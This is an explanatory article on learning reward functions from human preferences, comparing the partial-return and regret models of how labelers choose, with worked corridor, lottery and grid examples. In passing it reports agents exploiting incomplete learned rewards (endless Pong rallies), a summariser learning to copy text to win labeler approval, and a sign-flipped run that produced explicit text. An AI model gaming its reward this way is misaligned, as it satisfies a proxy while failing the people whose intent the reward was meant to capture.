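# Learning reward functions from human preferences, and the dispute over what the learned function means

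## How a reward function is inferred from choices between pairs

Learning a reward function from human preferences is a way to train an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. A person looks at two short examples of the system's behaviour and says which is better. A computer uses many such choices to fit a reward function, which scores behaviour, and the system then practises until its behaviour scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised its present form with video games and simulated robots, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central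 method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time.

Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But each choice carries little information, because it records only which answer the person preferred, and both may be wrong.

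Most people in the field call the fitted function a reward function. The name reflects an assumption that Casper and colleagues state in their formal description of RLHF, that the labeler (the person who makes the choices) has desires consistent with some reward function and that the choices are noisy evidence about it. Even if this is true, it doesn't specify how the hidden reward function leads to a choice between two clips. Researchers disagree about this, and the answer affects what the fitted function means. Following the disagreement requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, all of which can be introduced with a very small example.

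### A corridor with two cells

In a simple example, a corridor consists of cell A, cell B and a goal, in that order from left to right. An agent in A or B can move one cell left or right at each step. If it moves left from A, it hits the wall and stays in A. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal.

The agent's position is the state and its move is the action. The reward function gives each step a number, which here is always −1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin". The return is the total reward from some moment until the end. An agent that starts in A and always goes right has a return of −2.

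Many tasks count later rewards for less than immediate ones. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1. The reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, the reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the walk from A to the goal has a return of −1.9. With γ = 0, only the next step counts, and because every step has a reward of −1, the agent has no reason to prefer moving right over moving left.

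Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a similar line of cells in which steps carry no penalty and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Setting γ = 1 causes trouble there too, because an agent that moves away from the goal can always come back and collect the same reward, so all actions have equal value. A discount factor of 0.9 restores the preference for the short route. In the corridor, the penalty per step already creates that preference, so γ can stay at 1 from here on.

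The state value is the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state under a given policy. If the agent chooses each step by tossing a coin, the value of A is −6 and that of B is −4, because the agent spends a lot of time walking back and forth. Under an optimal policy, one that earns the highest expected return from every state, the values are −2 and −1. "State value" will mean the value under an optimal policy unless another policy is named.

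The action value is the return from taking a particular action now and acting optimally afterwards. Going left from B costs 1 and puts the agent in A, from where the goal is two more steps away, so the action value is −3. Going right from B has an action value of −1. Subtract the state value from the action value and the result is the optimal advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here Q* is the action value, V* the state value, s the state and a the action. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. For the corridor the numbers are these:

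| Cell | Action | Reward | Action value | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, to B | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| A | left, into the wall | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| B | right, to the goal | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | left, to A | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Going left from B has an optimal advantage of −2 because it wastes two steps, one going left and one coming back.

Advantage can be positive when it is measured against an ordinary policy instead of the best one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this to chess, where a move's advantage is how much it gains over the player's habit. For the coin-tossing agent, going right from A has an advantage of +1. Measured against perfect play, the best move has an advantage of zero and any worse move has a negative advantage.

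The reward and advantage columns of the table describe the same task, but an agent would use them differently. The rewards are all equal, so an agent that has only the rewards must look ahead to find out that right is better than left. An agent that has the advantages can skip this planning and take the action with the highest advantage in its current cell.

### From recorded choices to a fitted function

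When nobody knows the values in the reward column, people can watch the agent and say which behavior they prefer. The computer then infers the rewards from their choices in four steps.

1. Show the labeler two segments, that is, two short stretches of behaviour. In one the agent might step right from B to the goal, and in the other it might step left from B to A. The segments consist of states and actions and contain no rewards.
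2. Record the choice. The record holds the two segments and a label: 1 and 0 if the labeler preferred the first, 0 and 1 if the second, and a half each for a tie.
3. Assume a preference model, which is a formula for the probability that a labeler prefers one segment to another, given a reward function.
4. Adjust the function until the recorded choices come out as likely as possible under that formula.

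The labels are often less detailed than the preferences people expressed. Lambert describes interfaces with an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, and says developers then reduce these ratings to a win or loss for training.

Nearly everyone uses the same formula in step 3, the Bradley–Terry model. In its original form each item in a comparison has a positive strength, and the chance that it wins is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score, any number can serve as a score, and the formula becomes the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

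$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

If two segments have scores of 2 and 1, their strengths are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72. A labeler who follows this model picks the first segment with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73.

Lambert notes that only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 probability of choosing the higher-scored option as any other pair one point apart. Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The formula therefore assumes that human error depends on the gap, with people choosing almost at random when two options are close and almost consistently when they are far apart.

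Step 4 needs a measure of how badly the current function fits the recorded choices. The standard measure is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

The two μ's are the label from step 2, and the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. For a comparison with a clear winner, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the labeler's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the first segment and 1.31 if the labeler chose the second. Minimising the total loss is the same as finding the reward function that makes all the recorded choices most probable.

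In the example, the formula gave a probability of 0.27 to the choice that did not happen, which is also the size of the loss's slope with respect to each score. Raising the winner's score by 0.27 and lowering the loser's by the same amount widens the gap from 1 to 1.54. The probability of the recorded choice rises to 0.82, and the loss falls to 0.19.

If many labelers see the same pair and 27 in 100 choose the lower-scored segment, their choices keep the gap between the two scores at about 1. Disagreement is useful because its rate sets the size of the gap. When everybody agrees, nothing in the data stops the gap from growing.

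### Which property of a segment gets the score

The explanation so far took the two segments' scores as given. But the computer starts with a candidate reward function, and someone has to decide how to calculate each segment's score from it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the loss "under-specified" until the preference model is defined.

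Suppose that the labeler compares the two one-step segments from cell B and chooses the one that steps right, to the goal. The true reward function gives −1 for every step. If people choose by partial return, the sum of the rewards inside a segment, then the scores are −1 and −1, the probability of this choice is one half, and the loss is 0.69. If they choose by the quality of the decisions, and a segment's score is the sum of its optimal advantages, then the scores are 0 and −2, the probability is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. The labeler, the choice and the reward function are the same in both calculations, so calculating the loss also requires an assumption about what drives the choice.

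Suppose that people judge decisions, but the computer fits a reward function assuming that they add up rewards. It will not settle on the true reward function, which is −1 for every step, because it can lower the loss by giving "right from B" a higher number than "left from B".

A preference model therefore rests on two separate assumptions, one about which property of a segment people respond to and one about the noise in their responses. Researchers can change either without the other. The regret model that Knox and colleagues propose keeps the logistic formula but changes the property, scoring a segment by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) treats Bradley–Terry preferences as still a standard assumption in RLHF, notes that it can be limiting, and also considers choices that follow the reward function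 without noise. The dispute over what the learned function means is mostly about the property, and both main camps accept the logistic curve.

### Two kinds of inductive bias

Many reward functions are compatible with any finite record of choices, and a learning method must select one. Its inductive bias is whatever leads it to select one function over another, independent of the data. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, observe that such a bias can express an assumption about the process that generated the data or about the space of possible solutions. Their example of an assumption about the process is fitting a straight line by least squares, which amounts to assuming that a line plus random noise produced the points. They add that a bias that does not match the problem can make results worse.

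The preference model, which supplies the formula in the loss, is an assumption about how people make the choices in the data. An assumption of this kind is called an inductive bias because it steers the learner towards one interpretation of the choices before any have been collected. Knox and colleagues do not describe it in those terms. They write that the usual "assumption" about human preferences is flawed, or that one "preference model" is better than another.

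How the learned function generalises also depends on the structure of the learner, whatever the loss. Suppose that labelers have only compared steps out of cell B, and that they preferred going right. If the learner is a table with a separate entry for each cell and action, the entries for A keep their initial values. If it has only one number for "right" and one for "left", the preference applies to A as well. Both learners fit the recorded choices equally well. Going right from A is correct in this corridor, but in a longer one with the goal at the left-hand end, the same generalisation could send the agent the wrong way.

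Real reward models are usually large neural networks, which are flexible enough to behave like either learner. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes such networks as having a soft inductive bias, meaning they can represent a huge range of functions but have a mild bias toward the simpler ones among those that fit. Designers can add biases of their own, such as a penalty on large parameters, which stops the gap between two scores from growing forever when all labelers agree. They can also rule out most functions from the start. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* does this for one method, EARS, by assuming a linear reward function, which makes it possible to efficiently choose the next comparison to ask about.

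The two biases call for different remedies. If the learner has guessed wrongly about cell A, the obvious remedy is to collect comparisons that involve cell A. But more comparisons of the same kind will not correct a preference model that is wrong about how people choose. They might at least expose the mistake, if the model predicts people's choices badly.

That hope can fail, for a reason that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, make easy to see. They write both accounts of human choice as one formula, in which the score of a segment is the sum of some function g over its steps:

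$$P(1 \succ 2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_t g(\sigma_{1,t}) - \sum_t g(\sigma_{2,t})\right)$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two segments, and t counts the steps in each. If people choose by partial return, g is the reward function, but if they choose by the quality of the decisions, g is the optimal advantage. The same code can fit g directly in both cases and match the choices equally well.

In the corridor, labelers who add up rewards see four steps with equal penalties, so they choose at random between one-step segments, and the fitted g is the same for every step. Labelers who judge decisions produce a g of 0, −1, 0 and −2, the last column of the table, up to a constant added to every entry. An engineer who believes that people add up rewards will treat those four numbers as a reward function and train an agent to maximise their sum, even though they are optimal advantages, which already account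 for future rewards. Labelers may also do neither, in which case g is whatever function best fits their choices. The four steps of the learning rule do not determine whether the fitted function is a reward, an advantage or something else.

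## The case that people prefer the segment with more reward in it

Most work on learning rewards from preferences scores a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. Two papers did most to establish this practice, one on games and simulated robots in 2017 and one on text in 2019, but neither argues for it at length. In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues introduce the sum in one sentence, as a hidden factor that explains the labeler's judgments, and then show that a system built on it works. A fair case for partial return therefore starts with how well such systems performed.

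### Robots and video games, two seconds at a time

The 2017 system ran three processes at once. In the first, an agent acted in a simulator while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to collect more of the predicted reward. The second cut clips from the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person in pairs. The third kept refitting the reward model to the person's choices. Each update to the reward model changed the agent's behaviour, which changed the clips the person saw next.

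The clips lasted one to two seconds. Labelers could pick either clip, call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. If they couldn't tell, the researchers threw the pair away. An answer took three to five seconds on average, so a whole experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Riad Akrour and others had earlier asked people to compare whole trajectories. With short clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

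The reward model was an ensemble of three neural networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons. The system put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them. It also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of segments to have compared, drawing ten times as many pairs as it needed and keeping those on which the networks' predictions differed most. The researchers call this selection method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

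"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" adjusts the logistic formula because people make some mistakes however easy the question is. It assumes that 10% of answers are random, so the formula never gives either choice less than a 5% chance.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" measured success on tasks that already had a reward function, which was hidden from the agent. The Atari experiments also blacked out the on-screen score. For comparison, some experiments replaced the human with a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. This synthetic labeler therefore follows partial return, the sum of the rewards in a clip, without noise.

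On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human labels were enough to nearly match an agent that trained on the true reward. Human labels were between half as useful as synthetic labels and equally useful, depending on the task. The seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers used 5,500 human labels for each. With synthetic labels, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It improved a lot on Space Invaders and Breakout but didn't match ordinary reinforcement learning there. Human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse on most games. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences between human and synthetic labels don't mean much.

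Christiano and colleagues then taught behaviours for which they had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 choices that they made in less than an hour. They estimated that an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. According to the abstract of the published version, they gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

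One of their ablations (experiments that remove a component) shows why the three processes had to run together. When the reward model learned only from clips gathered at the start of training, it captured only part of the true reward, and the agent found strange ways to maximise that part. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless, repetitive rallies.

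### When the labels beat the true reward

In a few cases the agent did better when trained on labels than when trained on the reward function it was supposed to recover from them. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra reward for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. Casper and colleagues count this shaping among the advantages of RLHF, because labelers do it without having to think about it.

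A function that rewards steps towards a goal is no longer a plain record of the reward in each clip, which matters for the dispute. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) cites the 2017 results as a sign that people choose partly by the reward they expect to follow a clip. The three relevant results don't all support that reading.

The first concerns the robot tasks, where 1,400 labels produced slightly better performance than the true reward did. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned function gave positive reward to any behaviour usually followed by high reward. But those labels were synthetic. A program generated them using only the reward inside each clip, so the result is not evidence about how people choose. If the learned function did reward behaviour that precedes high reward, it must have learned to do so during the fitting. A robot clip contains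 between 15 and 60 steps and the label doesn't identify which of them earned the reward, so a network could plausibly give some credit to the steps just before.

Human labels also beat synthetic ones on Ant, a simulated walking robot. The researchers had told labelers to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this helped it learn. The task's own reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but a less useful one. The labelers may simply have been following instructions.

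The racing game Enduro provides better evidence. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it has few chances to learn that overtaking earns points. Labellers were instructed to favour passing as many cars as possible, but they tended to reward any progress towards passing one. An agent trained on their labels outperformed one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the real score.

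A defender of partial return can reply that the Enduro labelers were still adding up rewards, but with a reward function that gives credit for getting closer to the next car. This explanation is consistent with the data and keeps the partial return formula, but the defender must then accept that the fitted function is not the game's reward function.

### From clips to paragraphs of text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the same approach to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, and labelers wanted the continuation to be positive and happy in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles.

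Labelers chose the best of four answers to the same text rather than the better of two, because reading the text takes time and a four-way choice gives more information per text read. Extended to four answers, the formula gives the probability of choosing an answer as e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. An answer with a score of 2 against three answers with a score of 1 is chosen with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 3 × 2.72) ≈ 0.48.

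The reward model gave each complete answer one score. The "sum of rewards" in these experiments therefore had only one term, which makes the assumption that people add up rewards hard to notice.

Fine-tuning needed a safeguard, because a language model that does nothing but chase a high score soon stops writing English. Without one, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

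$$\text{reward in training} = s - \beta \ln\frac{p}{q}$$

Here s is the reward model's score for an answer, p is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and q is the probability that the original model gives it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. For the news summaries β was 0.1, so an answer that had become ten times as likely as it was under the original model lost 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 points, on a scale where the scores of the original model's answers had a standard deviation of 1. The penalty kept the text coherent and kept the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

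In the style tasks, after 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons instead made little difference.

The summarising experiments used up to 60,000 labels, and the results were odd. The table gives the share of texts for which at least two of three labelers preferred the 60,000-label model's summary to each alternative.

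| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 96% | 91% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat the human summaries but lost to a program that copies the opening of the text. Ziegler and colleagues found that their model had also learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, although it was good at skipping greetings and other preamble. Copying did keep its summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each set and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on the human-written summaries.

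The researchers offer two explanations for the copying. Nobody had told the labelers to penalise it, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers in a hurry may also have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the models matched the labelers' preferences, but that those preferences didn't always match the researchers'. The fault was in the labels, so a different formula for turning rewards into choices would not have prevented it.

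The labels were also noisy. Two labelers picked the same best answer 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for Reddit summaries, compared with 25% by chance. Even the researchers agreed with each other only a little over 60% of the time. Labelers had to weigh different kinds of faults against each other, since a summary can be accurate but miss the point, or cover everything but be clumsily written.

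Ziegler and colleagues also found it hard to collect labels while the model was training. Doing so seemed necessary for summaries, as it had been in Pong, but it complicated the software and let bad labelers do damage before anyone noticed. They planned to collect labels in batches instead. Some later researchers looked for even simpler procedures, such as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which needs no sampling from the model during fine-tuning.

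In one of their training runs, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote fluent English, but it was now being trained to produce the text that labelers would rate lowest. Labelers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out after it had finished.

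### What a simple sum has going for it

Partial return became the default after these papers. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the same summed-reward formula but warns that ignoring people's systematic biases could lead to poor inferences. Researchers have good reasons besides habit for using partial return.

One argument for partial return, the sum of the rewards in a segment, is that it is easy to compute for any candidate reward function. If labelers are instead assumed to judge decisions by regret (how far they fall short of the best ones), the computer needs the state values under an optimal policy, which change whenever the candidate reward function changes. In principle, it has to solve the whole task again after each adjustment. Knox and colleagues, who favour regret, use an approximation to avoid this. They concede that it is still slower than computing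 the sum and that finding suitable inputs for it may be difficult in complex tasks. They don't consider this a reason to keep using partial return, because researchers who infer rewards from demonstrations have made great progress despite a similar computational burden.

Judging segments by reward is also easier for the labeler, at least in principle. A labeler who judges by regret has to recognise the best decision on sight, and Knox and colleagues accept that people will be less able to do this where they lack expertise. Anyone can recognise the best decision in the two-cell corridor, but few people know the best sequence of joint movements for a one-legged backflip. People without that knowledge can still tell whether the robot in a clip flipped over.

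The best argument for partial return seems to be that it divides the labour between people, who say which events are good, and the agent, which works out how to bring them about. Reinforcement learning is a method for looking ahead, so if the rewards are right, the labelers don't need to look ahead themselves. This division would also let the agent find strategies that the labelers would never have thought of.

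The sum has no discount factor, which means assuming that the labeler doesn't care when in the clip a reward arrives. Christiano and colleagues say that adding a discount factor, or estimating it from people's choices, would also be reasonable.

### Where the two accounts agree exactly

For some comparisons the choice between reward and regret makes no difference at all. Suppose that actions have certain outcomes, so that luck plays no part. Knox and colleagues show that the regret of a segment is then

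$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\text{partial return}(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

A segment's regret is the return that was available at its start, minus what the agent collected and what it can still collect from where it ended up. If two segments begin in the same state and run to the end of the task, the first term is the same for both, and the last is zero because no reward is left. Their regrets then differ only by their partial returns.

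In the corridor, one agent steps right from B to the goal, and another goes left to A and then right twice. Their partial returns are −1 and −3, and their regrets are 0 and 2. The gap is 2 on both measures, so both accounts predict that labelers will prefer the first segment with probability 0.88. (The first agent can wait at the goal for two steps with no reward, which makes the segments equal in length.) If the clips stop after one step, the partial returns are equal and the two accounts no longer agree.

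Ziegler's experiments come close to meeting these conditions. All four answers follow the same text, adding a given word to a text always has the same result, and the labeler sees each answer to its end. Comparisons of whole trajectories also meet the conditions if the trajectories start in the same state and chance doesn't affect what happens. The clips in the 2017 experiments generally don't meet them, because they come from the middle of an episode and usually begin in different states, which Christiano and colleagues admit complicates the interpretation of people's choices. The two accounts differ because of these short clips, which made the method practical.

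### Avoiding trouble with a constant

Partial return has a known weakness that designers can often avoid. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both sums equally. The predicted choices stay the same, so the data cannot determine the constant, even though the constant can change what the agent does.

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, describe an agent that has to reach a goal with a box in the way. It can push the box into a corner, which is quick but irreversible, or take a longer route that does no harm. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the irreversible push and 0 otherwise. The quick route takes five steps and earns 0, while the careful one takes seven and earns 1, so the agent takes the careful one. If the reward is lowered by 1 at every step, the quick route earns −5 and the careful one −6, so the agent pushes the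 box into the corner. Labelers who choose clips by their total reward would make the same choices between equal-length clips under both functions.

The remedy is to make every episode equally long. If an episode always lasts ten steps, and the agent waits at the goal once it gets there, subtracting 1 per step takes 10 points from both routes. The careful route again scores higher, with −9 against −10. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments, but they give a different reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals that falling is important, and they wanted the agent to learn this from the labels alone. Knox and colleagues have since proved that partial return can fail to determine the right behaviour in several settings. They suspect that fixed lengths became common partly because partial return does badly without them.

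Christiano and colleagues also shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero, because the comparisons don't determine the average. This picks out one function, but not necessarily the right one when episodes vary in length. Frye and Feige note that a designer could tune the average by trial and error, but would have to repeat this for each new task, and some of the trials could be unsafe.

### What a two-second clip leaves out

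Even with fixed episodes, partial return leaves out the values of a clip's starting and ending states, which the equation for regret includes. A clip of one or two seconds usually begins after the agent has got into its situation and ends before the consequences occur. Critics want defenders to concede that this information can matter to the person watching, and that seems hard to deny.

The 2017 instructions from Christiano and colleagues told labelers to choose the clip in which better things happened and to "only decide on events you actually witness". For the games, they added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation, or whether it had more lives left. An agent that was already dead when the clip began counted as playing averagely. In effect, the instructions asked people to choose the way the partial-return account assumes they do, which may partly explain the good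 results. Christiano and colleagues had also removed the robots' penalties for using large forces, because labelers can't see forces in a video.

Longer clips would leave less out. Christiano and colleagues found that each longer clip was more informative and, in Atari games, often easier to judge because it gave more context. But longer clips were less informative per frame and took longer to watch. The researchers settled on roughly the shortest clips that didn't make labelers waste time working out what was going on.

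This can matter a lot in their Atari games. Points are rare in some of them, so both clips in a pair fairly often contained no reward. The synthetic labeler marked these pairs as ties. A person who watches two such clips of Pong may see the ball heading straight for the agent's paddle in one and well out of its reach in the other. If the person prefers the first, the learned reward function can fit that choice only by assigning more reward to the frames of that clip, even though neither player scored in either clip.

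## The case that people judge the quality of the decisions

Someone who prefers the Pong clip in which the ball is heading for the paddle is judging something that the points scored in the clip don't measure. In 2022 Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge the quality of the play. On their account, people tend to prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best available. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published their paper in 2024.

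Knox's lecture slides, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, compare a preference model to a model of head movements. If a household service offers to take your child swimming and you nod, you mean yes in most countries but no in Bulgaria. A service with the wrong model of nodding would do the opposite of what you want. Knox complains that researchers had never checked their model of what drives people's choices between clips.

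### A walk in a grid and a car near a wall

Knox and colleagues introduce their account with two pictures. One shows a grid where each step has a reward of −1 and the agent should reach a goal as fast as possible. The agent walks away from the goal in one two-step clip and towards it in another. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a labeler who adds up rewards has no reason to prefer either. Each step away from the goal wastes two steps, like going left from B in the corridor, so the first clip has a regret of 4 and the second has a regret of 0. With this gap of 4, the logistic formula gives a probability of 0.98 that a labeler who compares regrets picks the second clip.

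The other picture shows two cars moving at high speed near a brick wall. One is about to hit the wall, and the other has just escaped a crash with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −100. The first car starts the clip in safety, with a state value of 0, receives no penalty, and ends in a state worth −100, so its regret is 100. The second car starts in a state worth −1, because a scrape is the best outcome still possible. It receives the −1 and ends in safety, so its regret is 0. But the first car has the higher partial return, or sum of rewards during the clip, so a labeler who chooses by partial return would prefer it with probability 0.73.

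Knox and colleagues also explain the second result by saying that the scraped car "greatly improves its state values". This doesn't quite fit their formula. State values assume a perfect driver, who was never going to crash, so in an optimal segment without chance the state value rises by exactly the penalty incurred, which here is 1. A viewer who feels relieved at the escape is probably imagining an ordinary driver, who might have crashed.

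Both pictures are appeals to intuition. In a talk called *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) said that people strongly tend to prefer the agent that walks towards the goal, and few would disagree. But anyone who considers what happens after the clip would prefer that agent, whether or not they judge by regret, so the grid is better evidence against partial return than for regret in particular.

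The two accounts should differ most in tasks where the reward stays constant until the end. Knox and colleagues give chess, go and football as examples, along with any task where the aim is to reach a goal quickly. In chess, if only the result earns a reward, every clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of 0, whether it shows a brilliant move or a blunder.

### How the intermediate values cancel

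Suppose for now that every action has a certain outcome. The regret of a single step is the value of the state where it began, minus the reward it earned and the value of the state it led to:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma_t) = V^*(s_t) - \left[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\right]$$

If the step was optimal, the reward plus the value of the new state equals the value of the previous state, and the regret is 0. Otherwise, the regret is the return lost by taking that step.

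The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. For two steps it is

$$\left[V^*(s_0) - r_0 - V^*(s_1)\right] + \left[V^*(s_1) - r_1 - V^*(s_2)\right] = V^*(s_0) - \left[r_0 + r_1 + V^*(s_2)\right]$$

The value of the middle state, V*(s₁), appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. In a longer segment, the values of all the intermediate states cancel in the same way. The regret is therefore the start state's value minus the sum of the partial return and the end state's value. If the agent in the grid starts three steps from the goal and walks two steps away, it ends five steps from the goal, and the regret is −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. If it walks two steps towards the goal instead, the regret is −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0.

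With a discount factor, Knox and colleagues multiply the regret of step t by γᵗ, and the intermediate values still cancel.

In a deterministic environment, the calculation of regret includes partial return. Under this model, the labeler adds up the rewards in the clip and also counts how much the agent's situation improved or got worse. Knox and colleagues also considered a model that leaves out the value of the clip's starting state, because they found it plausible that labelers would ignore it.

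### Why luck has to come out

The formula fails when outcomes depend on chance, because the better decision can have the worse outcome. Knox and colleagues use the example of a lottery ticket that costs 2 and has a 1 in 100 chance of paying 100. On average a buyer loses 1, so the best decision is not to buy, and the state value is 0. A buyer who wins is 98 better off. The formula for deterministic outcomes would give this buyer a regret of 0 − 98 = −98, which is lower, and therefore better, than the regret of 0 for the optimal decision.

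To fix this, Knox and colleagues measure the luck in each step and add it back. Luck is what the agent actually got, meaning the reward plus the value of the new state, minus what it could expect when it chose the action:

$$\text{luck}_t = \left[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\right] - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$$

For the lottery, the results are as follows.

| Segment | Partial return | Regret before the correction | Luck | Regret |
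|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy and lose | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Buy and win | 98 | −98 | 99 | 1 |

Both buyers now have a regret of 1, because they made the same mistake. When the two expressions are added, the reward and the new state value cancel, and only the state value and the action value remain:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

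This is the general definition, the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed. It is zero for every optimal segment and positive for every other one, however lucky, and the proof that regret-based choices can identify the optimal policies relies on this property. The preference model puts it into the logistic formula:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \text{logistic}\left(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\right)$$

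A labeler who follows this model has a 0.73 probability of preferring the person who didn't buy a ticket, even over the winner, while a labeler who adds up rewards almost always prefers the winner.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat the uncorrected formula as an account of human choice in its own right. They reverse its sign and call it the change in expected return. On this account, people care about where the agent started and ended up, but they give the agent credit for luck. The 2022 paper had already noted that this version seemed to suit people who judge outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a delivery van that can enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the van is far from its destination and a mistake when it is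 close, though even then the van may come out somewhere better. They also point out that the two kinds of judgment provide complementary information, since judgments of outcomes show that winning the lottery is better than losing, while judgments of decisions show that buying a ticket is unwise.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) defines regret differently. It argues that regret should depend on the policy that produced the segment, so negative regret should not be equated with optimal advantage. It measures regret as the best possible return minus the policy's expected return after the action, including the effect of its later mistakes. In the two-cell corridor, stepping right from A is the best move and has an optimal advantage of 0. If the agent tosses a coin for every later step, its expected return after that move is −5, compared with a best possible −2, so the regret is 3.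 Knox and colleagues assess each decision as if optimal behaviour followed it, so they assign the same move a regret of 0.

### What labelers would have to be like

The regret model assumes that the noise in people's choices follows a logistic model, that people can recognise optimal behaviour, and that they prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes. Knox and colleagues list these assumptions. In their 2023 paper, they argue that regret describes people better than partial return does, but add that regret "does not universally describe human preferences".

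The logistic noise is the least controversial of these, because the partial return account uses it too. Economists and psychologists know it as the Luce–Shepard choice rule, after work from the 1950s. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge its limitations but note that another formula could use regret equally well. They also test a version without noise, in which people always choose the segment with less regret. Knox and colleagues tried adding a fixed rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but this didn't improve the fit to their human data.

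Recognising optimal behaviour demands much more, especially of labelers without expertise. Knox and colleagues reply that many methods for learning from demonstrations make a similar assumption, that people can perform the task optimally or nearly so. Being common doesn't make the assumption true, although recognising good play is probably easier than producing it.

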